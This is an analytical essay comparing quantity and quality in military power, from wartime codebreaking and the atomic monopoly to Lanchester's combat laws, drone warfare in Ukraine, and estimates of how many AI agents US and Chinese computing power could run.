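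Speed mattered because the messages quickly lost their value. When a German submarine spotted a convoy, it radioed the convoy's position so that other submarines could gather for an attack. If Bletchley read the message within hours, the Royal Navy could steer the convoy away. A solution that came weeks later might reveal something about German habits, but it could not save the ships. A codebreaking service with too few machines could therefore solve every message and still be of little use to the convoys, because the solutions came too late.

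Faster codebreaking machines did not speed up every step of the work. Wilcox says that operators took ten minutes to change the wheels on a British bombe and another 35 to 50 to set up its connections. A machine 26 times as fast would cut a two-hour search to less than five minutes, but operators would still spend up to an hour preparing the machine.

The same pattern could appear if two states used AI agents to look for flaws in each other's software, since a flaw is much less useful once the other side has fixed it. A defender might also be able to make the search much harder with little effort, as Germany did with its rotors.

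But unlike an AI chip, a bombe could do only one job, and it could not design better bombes. Poland and Britain depended on a few mathematicians for their methods. If a state's AI agents can do research, more computing power may give it better methods as well as faster searches.

### Atomic bombs, 1945 to 1949

The American atomic monopoly is the best historical test of whether possession alone is enough. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, did not test one until August 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years.

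The United States had very few atomic bombs, though. The official figures in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) are lower than those in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a series reposted by the Indian disarmament group CNDP.

| Year | US bombs (Department of Energy) | US bombs (CNDP) | Soviet bombs (CNDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
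| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Both series show a tiny stockpile for the first two years and rapid growth from 1948. Even the lower figures may exaggerate what the United States could have used at short notice. In April 1947 it probably had the parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

In September 1945, when the United States had enough material for one or two atomic bombs, its air force asked for at least 123, and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. By the official count, the American stockpile passed 123 in 1949, the year the country's nuclear monopoly ended, and 466 in 1952. The air force evidently thought a war against the Soviet Union would take many more bombs than the handful needed to destroy a few cities.

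The size of the American stockpile was also a closely guarded secret. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". McMahon had written much of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, yet he said only a few officials knew the answer. Secrecy could help America, because a rival that did not know how small the stockpile was might fear it more.

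The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals that linked the city's western sectors to western Germany. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied the city with food and coal until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

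The bomb may still have helped. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes or seize West Berlin, where they heavily outnumbered the Western garrisons. Fear of atomic attack could be part of the reason, but so could fear of another long war with the United States, which would have been terrible even without atomic weapons. At most, the monopoly helped the United States keep what it already had. It did not let the United States dictate Soviet actions in the rest of Germany or in Eastern Europe.

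This counts against the idea that the first state to have a powerful new technology can automatically impose its will. But a state leading in AI might not have to wait as long to build up a useful number of agents. Each atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, which took large factories a long time to produce. A state with a new model could run thousands of copies on its existing chips within a day. It might have enough agents to be useful while its rival had none of comparable ability, whereas the United States had only a few dozen bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly.

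In other ways the bomb was easier to turn into power than AI is. Other governments knew what it had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so an American threat needed little explanation. An AI agent needs access to a network, a weapon or a factory before it can do comparable damage. And if a state demonstrated a secret way into its rival's military computers, the rival might find the flaw and fix it. A government could therefore have an advantage but be unable to threaten a rival with it without risking its loss.

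### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would build hundreds of these missiles before the United States caught up. Late in 1959, US intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

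The CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) says that the late-1959 estimates were the first to treat the number of launchers as more important than the total number of missiles. Launchers were the right thing to count, because a missile in a warehouse could not take part in a surprise attack. Counting a rival's AI chips poses a similar problem, because chips without electricity or a data centre cannot run agents.

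John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, his new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and McNamara's deputy examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites in January 1961. The launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large and easy to spot, but the two men found none. In February, McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet missile programme.

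US intelligence took longer to revise its estimate. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), the estimate from September 1961, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. The earlier projection had been at least five times too high. Air force intelligence disagreed with the new figure and thought there had been about 50. Even then, the agencies claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where they most expected to find such missiles.

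The estimate's explanation was that Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. They had the technology first but only in small numbers, which their propaganda hid. They did have an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. By CNDP's figures, the United States had 24,126 nuclear warheads in total in 1961, almost ten times the Soviet Union's 2,471, even though it feared it was behind.

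The mistaken belief in a missile gap added to the pressure for a faster American build-up. Early in 1961 Kennedy sped up production of submarine-launched missiles, and later that year he expanded the force of land-based ones, although by autumn his government knew that the United States was ahead. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The missile gap cannot explain all of this growth, since the United States already had more than 15,000 warheads in 1959. Most of the later warheads added little to deterrence once each side could be sure of retaliating.

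The wrong count also affected the Berlin crisis of 1961, when the Soviet Union again threatened Western access to the city. Weapons and Warfare recounts that American officials realised how far ahead they were only during that summer. The official estimate in June was still cautious. In October the US government publicly revealed its superiority. A year later the Soviet Union placed medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think it did so partly to make up for its shortage of long-range ones.

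A state trying to count its rival's AI would have some of the same tools. Satellites can find large data centres, and the electricity they use gives a rough idea of how many chips they hold. But photographs do not show which model is running there, how many copies there are, or whether they are doing civilian or military work. In the 1950s American analysts overestimated a force of large missiles on fixed launchers by a factor of five or more, but they could correct the mistake within two years because the launchers were visible from space. There is no comparable way to check for a file of model weights.

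## Numbers in combat: when quantity outweighs quality

A state with fewer weapons than its rival can try to compensate with better ones. How much better they must be is now a practical question for governments that buy drones, because one fighter jet costs as much as thousands of small drones. An outnumbered force may need machines twice as good as the enemy's in one kind of battle and four times as good in another, depending on how the machines fight.

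### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a simple model of battle during the First World War. Suppose side A has A machines, side B has B machines, and every machine can see and shoot at the enemy. Each of A's machines destroys a enemy machines per minute, and each of B's destroys b. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Side A loses machines at the rate bB, where B is the number of enemy machines and b is the effectiveness of each. Side B likewise loses machines at the rate aA. The quantities aA² and bB² therefore both fall at the rate 2abAB, so the difference between them stays the same throughout the battle. If aA² is larger at the start, B runs out of machines first. A force's strength is thus its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

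Suppose A has 1,000 drones that are each four times as effective as B's, and B has 2,000. A's strength is 4 × 1,000², or 4 million, and B's is 2,000², also 4 million. The battle is a draw, and both sides lose all their drones. If B had 2,500 drones, its strength would be 6.25 million, and it would win with 1,500 drones left. The number of drones is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more machines.

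Speed enters the model through a and b, because a machine's effectiveness is the number of shots it fires per minute multiplied by the chance that a shot destroys its target. Doubling the rate of fire doubles a force's strength, while doubling the number of machines quadruples it. If a rival doubles its numbers, a state's own machines must fire four times as fast to keep up.

The result is different if the two sides can't aim, for example when artillery fires into a wood where the enemy is hiding. More shells then hit something if there are more machines in the wood, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

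dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Now aA and bB fall at the same rate, so aA − bB stays constant. Under this linear law, quality and numbers count equally. A's 1,000 drones have a strength of 4,000 against B's 2,000, so A wins with 500 drones left. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a small increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under the square law, but not under the linear one.

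A small force with good machines should therefore avoid a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that it can do this by hiding, so that the enemy has to fire blindly, or by catching the enemy in separate groups. If A's 1,000 drones fought B's 2,000 in two groups of 1,000, A would have 866 left after the first fight and 707 after the second, a clear victory instead of a draw. A very large force may also be unable to use all its machines at once. The better machines then find targets easily, while most of the larger force never gets to fire.

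In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) simulated battles between drone swarms. Between 50 and 100 attackers flew towards a valuable target, 30 to 400 defenders flew out to meet them, and each drone fired at its nearest enemy. The number of defenders needed to stop the attack rose in proportion to the number of attackers, but only as the 0.6 power of the attackers' relative rate of fire. Attackers that fired twice as fast therefore required only about 1.5 times as many defenders, close to the 1.4 times that the square law predicts.

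Lanchester's model leaves out range and tactics, and both mattered in the simulation. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. In one battle, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders with identical weapons and destroyed the target because the attackers steered around the defenders while the defenders flew straight at them. Clark and colleagues have not yet tested these results with real drones.

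### Missile and drone salvos

Lanchester's machines keep shooting until the enemy destroys them. A missile or an exploding drone can strike only once, so the damage comes in bursts. U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) describes missile battles between ships as exchanges of "pulses of combat power". Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives a simple equation for them. If A ships fire at B ships, then

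B's ships put out of action = (αA − yB) / w

Each of A's ships fires α accurate missiles, each of B's ships can stop y of them, and w hits put one of B's ships out of action. The same equation with the sides swapped gives A's losses.

Suppose two fleets of ten ships fire at the same moment. Each ship fires eight accurate missiles, can stop six, and is out of action after two hits. Each fleet faces 80 missiles and stops 60, and the other 20 put all ten of its ships out of action. If one fleet has twelve ships instead, it stops 72 of the 80 missiles and loses four ships, while its opponent still loses all ten.

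With ten ships on each side, whichever fleet fired first would win without losing a ship. Hughes calls such situations unstable because the side with the greater combat power doesn't reliably win. The risk increases as ships' striking power grows faster than their ability to survive.

Hughes found that numerical advantage was the most consistently valuable attribute of a force. A fleet outnumbered two to one needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the ability to absorb hits. However, his basic equation leaves out range and scouting. A ship that can find all enemy ships and hit them from beyond their missile range is safe as long as it can keep its distance.

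The same arithmetic applies to drones attacking a base. If its defences can stop 100 drones, an attack by 100 does nothing, one by 110 gets 10 through, and one by 120 gets 20 through. Sending 120 drones instead of 110 does twice the damage with only 9 per cent more drones.

Real defences are less predictable. In *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*, Armstrong adds chance to the model and warns that the average number of surviving ships can be very misleading. For example, an average of five could mean an even chance of ten survivors or none.

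A defender can also run out of interceptors. *Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the 39-day war that began in February 2026. It also reports that American, Israeli and Gulf air defences destroyed 1,700 of Iran's drones and ballistic missiles. The United States used up roughly half of its Patriot missiles in the process.

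A Patriot missile costs about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed drone about $35,000, so Iran could build about 114 drones for the price of one Patriot. Some recent estimates put the Shahed at $7,000. The newer Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, which is less than half the higher estimate for a Shahed but about twice the lower one. Whether a defender can afford to match the attacker's numbers may depend on which estimate is right.

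### When both sides add forces

An arms race usually makes both sides' forces larger. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask whether this growth helps the attacker or the defender. In their model of an invasion, it helps the attacker at first, then the defender as the forces keep growing.

Suppose a border has ten points where an attacker might strike, and at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker concentrates its army at as few points as possible and loses two soldiers for every defender it meets there.

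| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

Small armies leave gaps that a concentrated attacker can exploit. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can guard every point well enough to leave no such gaps. The political scientist Stephen Biddle and his colleagues found the same pattern in a much more detailed model, published in 1991. France's Maginot Line may be a historical example. It left the Belgian border uncovered, partly because of cost, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have held out better if both sides had had twice the resources.

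They find a similar pattern in the search for software flaws. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker will have, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't found. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero. Automated tools might help the defender sooner, because two sides with similar tools may tend to find the same flaws.

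Missile defence probably doesn't reach the later stage. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. That means 25 out of 100 missiles, but 250 out of 1,000. To stop nearly all of them, the defender would have to fire so many interceptors that they would interfere with one another.

Defensive drones may do better because they can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think very large swarms might eventually favour the defender, but they are far from certain. They expect growing numbers of drones to help the attacker until then.

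### How well the models fit real battles

Lanchester's laws fit the historical record poorly. MacKay describes attempts to apply them to the 1943 tank battle of Kursk and the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes, but neither battle matched either law well. Some analysts have therefore used a more flexible formula, in which a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers raised to the power α. α is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law.

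D. S. Hartley's analysis of many battles, cited by MacKay, implies an α of 0.7. Doubling a force's numbers would then multiply its strength by only 1.6, while doubling its effectiveness would still double it. This is some evidence against the square law as a general rule, but the best value of α varied so much between battles that nobody could use the formula to predict the next one. MacKay finds the poor fit unsurprising because the square law assumes a continuous fight in which everyone takes part, and the well-recorded battles were more often a series of small, separate engagements.

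Models of naval combat have a related problem. Hughes describes a study in which T. R. Beall found that a simple model could reproduce past battles if he entered the actual hit rates, the times when ships opened fire and the targets they chose. Without that information, even a very detailed model would have failed. A planner could use the salvo model to compare two drone designs, but not to forecast the result of a war.

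Biddle thinks that the way armies use their forces explains the outcome of battles better than numbers or technology do. *Military Power* (2004) argues that firepower has been so deadly since the First World War that armies survive it only by using cover, spreading out, moving in small units and combining different weapons. An army that does this loses far less to superior weapons than one that stays exposed. On this view, the American-led coalition lost so few troops in the 1991 Gulf War partly because Iraqi mistakes left Iraqi soldiers exposed to better technology. A similar technological lead might achieve much less against a more skilful army.

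If Biddle is right, the values of a and b in Lanchester's equations depend on how both sides fight as well as on the weapons they use. Scharre cites Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. With gaps that small, skill and numbers could easily decide the outcome.

### Ukraine and Russia

Both sides in Ukraine have used millions of small drones, so the war is the best available test of what large numbers achieve. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukrainian output at 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. Scharre also puts Ukrainian output at 4 million a year and says the US Army is acquiring only 50,000, a ratio of 80 to 1. Euromaidan Press cites a Bloomberg figure of 100,000 combat drones a year for the United States as a whole.

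Estimates of Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary widely. Serhiy Boev, the deputy defence minister, said the country planned to make seven million, while a TechRadar article is titled *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Sasipornkarn (2025), in *Ukraine*, reports that the country claimed in November 2025 that it could make up to 20 million with enough funding.

Some of these numbers describe what factories could make, and others what they have made or what soldiers have received. In *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine claims that the country can make more than eight million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. Pilots steer these small drones by watching video from their cameras. Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were due to receive three million of them in 2025,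 almost two and a half times as many as the year before (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The figures for Russia are vaguer. Scharre says Russia has made tens of thousands of attack drones based on Iranian designs, but that figure leaves out its small battlefield drones.

The drones have been deadly. Ukraine's security council credits FPV drones with 60 per cent of Russian losses. The airpower analyst Justin Bronk writes in *America's Drone Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs, that small drones account for up to 70 per cent of casualties in some parts of the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, a later defence minister, said Ukraine had struck more than 800,000 verified Russian targets with drones during 2026, according to TechRadar. Ukraine has an interest in high figures, and a strike doesn't always destroy its target.

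But millions of drones have not enabled either army to break through. Scharre notes that drones constantly watching the battlefield make it hard for either side to gather a large force. Without concentrating its forces, a larger army can't benefit from the square law. The front looks rather like the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, in which the defender covers every point, though minefields and fortifications have also helped to hold it.

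Bronk argues in the same Foreign Affairs essay that cheap drones have been so effective partly because neither side controls the air or has been able to carry out large manoeuvres since mid-2023. Cheap drones might be much less useful to an army facing an opponent with a strong air force.

At sea, drones have changed the balance more. In the first two years of the war, Ukraine used drone boats and anti-ship missiles to sink 13 Russian ships and damage dozens more. Scharre points out that a $300,000 drone boat can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. This fits the salvo model, because a fleet has a few valuable targets and a handful of hits can disable each one.

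The number of drones a country makes is also a poor guide to how many it can use at once. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* points out that drones need trained operators and costly supporting equipment. If each pilot flies one FPV drone at a time, 10,000 pilots can fly only 10,000 drones at once, even if there are a million more in storage.

### Autonomous weapons in China, Russia and the United States

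Autonomy could make the number of drones that can fight together depend much less on the number of pilots. Many Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres to a target by themselves if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Scharre expects commanders eventually to direct swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones that coordinate their own movements.

China, Russia and the United States are all working towards this. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 *New York Times* report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites American officials who say that China is developing systems to let dozens of drones coordinate attacks without human input. *Mutually automated destruction*, a longer version of the report in *The Indian Express*, adds that China flew 67 drones in unison at an air show in 2016. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed drones that could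 fly into battle alongside fighter jets, and Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme for such aircraft was behind.

In 2014 Russia set a goal of making 30 per cent of its combat power autonomous by 2025. It tested an unmanned armoured vehicle in Syria in 2018, but the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets. Russia has had more success with the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving at a target. Human pilots originally flew the Lancet. Russia has since added autonomous targeting, and American officials say it is building Lancets that can pick their own targets.

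In the United States, the defence company Anduril began making an AI-backed combat drone called Fury in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, as part of an effort to catch up with China. The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. Frenkel and colleagues say it is unclear which country is furthest ahead, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still in development.

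The United States has found it harder to produce cheap drones in large numbers. Its Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly but yielded only hundreds. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the broader American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. The Pentagon now plans to spend more than $1 billion on 340,000 small drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each. The army wants at least a million by 2028, about a quarter of what Ukraine made in 2025.

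## How computing power sets the number of AI agents a state can run

The number of AI agents a state can run depends mainly on how much computing power it has and how much each agent uses. This is because a state can add an agent using only a share of the time on a chip, whereas it has to build each additional drone.

### From chips to agents

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight the model uses. Many models use only some of their weights, called active parameters, for each token. Producing a token therefore takes about two operations per active parameter.

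Write F for the number of operations that all of a state's chips can perform per second, and u for the share of this capacity that does useful work. If the model has P active parameters and each agent produces s tokens a second, then

number of agents = (F × u) / (2P × s)

Suppose a state has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as Nvidia's widely used H100. Together they perform 10²¹ operations per second, of which 10²⁰ are useful if 10 per cent of the capacity does useful work. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an agent producing 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ operations per second. The state can therefore run ten million agents, or ten per chip.

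| Change to the example | Agents |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| Two million chips instead of one million | 20 million |
| 30 per cent of capacity does useful work instead of 10 | 30 million |
| One trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion | 1 million |
| 100 tokens a second per agent instead of 50 | 5 million |

Doubling the agents' speed halves their number, so total token output stays the same. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, also assumes a useful share of only 10 per cent for the chips that served OpenAI's customers in 2024, because customers' requests are hard to group efficiently.

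The formula counts only arithmetic. For every token, a chip also has to fetch the model's weights and the agent's context (the text it is working with) from memory. A chip can fetch the weights once for many agents, but each agent's context takes up its own space in memory.

Dean gives the example of a hypothetical 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, fills 5 terabytes, and other uses take 1.8, which leaves 11 for the agents' contexts. That is enough for 440 agents if each keeps 20,000 tokens in its context, but only 44 if each keeps 200,000. Agents on long assignments have to keep track of a lot, so a chip running them may run out of memory well before it runs out of operations.

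### The same model, fewer "AI employees"

A country can train one of the world's best models with a small part of its chips. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, compares chips to production lines in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). A manufacturer with only a few lines can still make an excellent flagship product, but not in large numbers. Heim expected China to match the best American models during 2025. He thought this would matter less than people feared because the United States, with roughly ten times China's computing power, could run proportionally more "AI employees" in areas such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

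Heim's tenfold ratio is higher than his chart implies. In the chart, the United States has 77 per cent of total computing power and China has 12 per cent, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 per cent were in China, a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

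According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, customs records suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures ownership rather than location, and estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

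| Source | What it compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Total computing power | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | Advanced clusters, by location | 75% | 14% | 5.4 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power sold since 2022, by destination | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power owned by companies | over 70% (five firms) | just over 5% | about 14 |

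The ownership figures make China look weakest because they leave out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world total. Adding it to China's 5 per cent lowers the ratio of US to Chinese computing power from about 14 to about 9. Counting rented computing power would lower it further. Dean assumes that China uses about half of the AI computing power outside the United States and China, much of which is in Malaysia and Singapore.

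Figures based on location have a different weakness, because they may undercount China's computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled its list of more than 500 systems from public data, and China publishes little. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, therefore treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Heim told TIME that the numbers that would make the best metrics are not available.

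A ratio of between five and ten seems most likely, well below the 16 that 80,000 Hours reports. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If the United States had 72 per cent of them and China 10 per cent, the United States could run 144 million agents and China 20 million under the assumptions in the worked example. China would be far behind but could still run a very large number of agents.

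### Chip production and export controls

China's share of new chips is much smaller than its share of existing ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips was 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025, and expect it to be 1 to 2 per cent in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also far weaker, so its output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 26 times as many.

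Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed. Its best chip of 2026 performs about half as many operations per second as an H100 but fetches data from memory about as fast, and memory speed can matter more for running agents. Multiplying Epoch AI's production figures by each chip's memory speed gives Huawei about 8 per cent of Nvidia's total memory speed, if all of Nvidia's chips are as fast as its B300. The true figure is probably lower, because some of Nvidia's chips will be faster and Huawei's software is less mature.

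An earlier analysis, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reached a similar result with what it called very aggressive assumptions. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. Even with that assumption, the analysis projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

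Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Much of the memory in its recent chips came from foreign stockpiles or smugglers, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

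New chips matter because total computing power is growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold. A country that gets very few new chips for a year therefore loses much of its share, even if all its old chips keep running.

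If the United States received 72 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and China received only Huawei's, the American total would rise from 14.4 million H100-equivalents to 31 million, and the Chinese total from 2 million to 2.9 million. The ratio would rise from 7 to almost 11, so Heim's claim of a tenfold American advantage would be about right a year and a half after he made it.

China has obtained many chips from abroad. Heim reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about three million processor dies that reached Huawei through a Chinese front company in breach of American rules. The dies gave China computing power equivalent to about a million H100s. Nvidia also designed slightly weaker chips that the first export controls of 2022 did not cover, and sold them to China legally.

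In January 2026 the US government loosened its export controls, allowing sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 after case-by-case review. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips to be exported. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so a million of them would increase China's total by about half, enough for ten million more agents in the worked example. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that the shipments had stalled over regulation, and the same site's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero.

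These export decisions heavily affect how far the United States stays ahead. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that if the United States allowed no chip exports in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China. If it instead allowed sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, the ratio would fall to less than 4.

Electricity is much less of a problem for China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. But China needs more power per unit of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. OpenAI's data centres use roughly half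 as much per H100 equivalent. On the worked example's assumptions, the Horinger site could run about 810,000 agents. It has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### A stolen model in *AI 2027*

AI 2027, a detailed fictional account of the next few years, imagines what would happen if the United States and China had the same AI model and differed only in computing power. In the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in under two hours.

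By then China has moved 40 per cent of its computing power to a single protected site, so that site holds about 5 per cent of the world total. Dean, who wrote the scenario's hardware forecast, puts OpenBrain's share at about 14 per cent. If each side used the same share of its chips to run Agent-2 at the same speed, OpenBrain would have about three agents for every one at the Chinese site. The gap between the two countries is larger, but rival companies use most of the remaining American chips.

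The two sides have the same best model for only about a month. In March, OpenBrain's thousands of Agent-2 copies help it create Agent-3, and it runs 200,000 copies of the new model. In the scenario, these are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain's computing power gives it a new lead in capability as well as more agents. That lead depends on an assumption about how much agents speed up AI research. The assumption may be too optimistic, since Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI agents to AI research is not yet self-sustaining.

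Dean's forecast gives the following figures for OpenBrain's research agents, which use 6 per cent of its computing power.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

These are a scenario's assumptions, and they aren't entirely consistent. In his summary, Dean expects about a million copies at the end of 2027, but his table lists 600,000. He also calls his balance between the number of copies and their speed naive speculation.

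The formula suggests that Dean's early figures are too high. In the first quarter, 300,000 copies of a model with ten trillion parameters, each producing 230 tokens a second, would need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Dean gives them the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, which could perform at most 1.6 × 10²¹, even with very low-precision arithmetic that quadruples the number of operations they can perform. The chips would have to run at 86 per cent of their theoretical peak. At the 10 per cent he assumes for OpenAI's customers in 2024, they could run only about 35,000 copies. Research agents may be easier to group efficiently than customers' requests, but 86 per cent would still be remarkably high.

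Dean's hardware forecasts have been more accurate so far. In April 2025 he expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of the year, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 20 million. His forecast of a 12 per cent share for China is also close to recent estimates.

### When extra agents stop helping

Having seven times as many agents is worth much less if they can't divide the work. Suppose 95 per cent of a job can be shared among any number of agents, such as examining satellite images, and the other 5 per cent has to be done by one agent in sequence, such as combining the results into a single plan. If p is the share that can be divided, n agents finish the job

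1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With 100 agents the job goes 16.8 times as fast, and with 700 it goes 19.5 times as fast. The state with seven times as many agents finishes it only 16 per cent faster, and no number of agents could make it go more than 20 times as fast.

Each extra agent assigned to the same problem also adds less to the chance of solving it. If each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 459 agents have a 99 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, so a rival that assigns ten times as many can add at most one percentage point.

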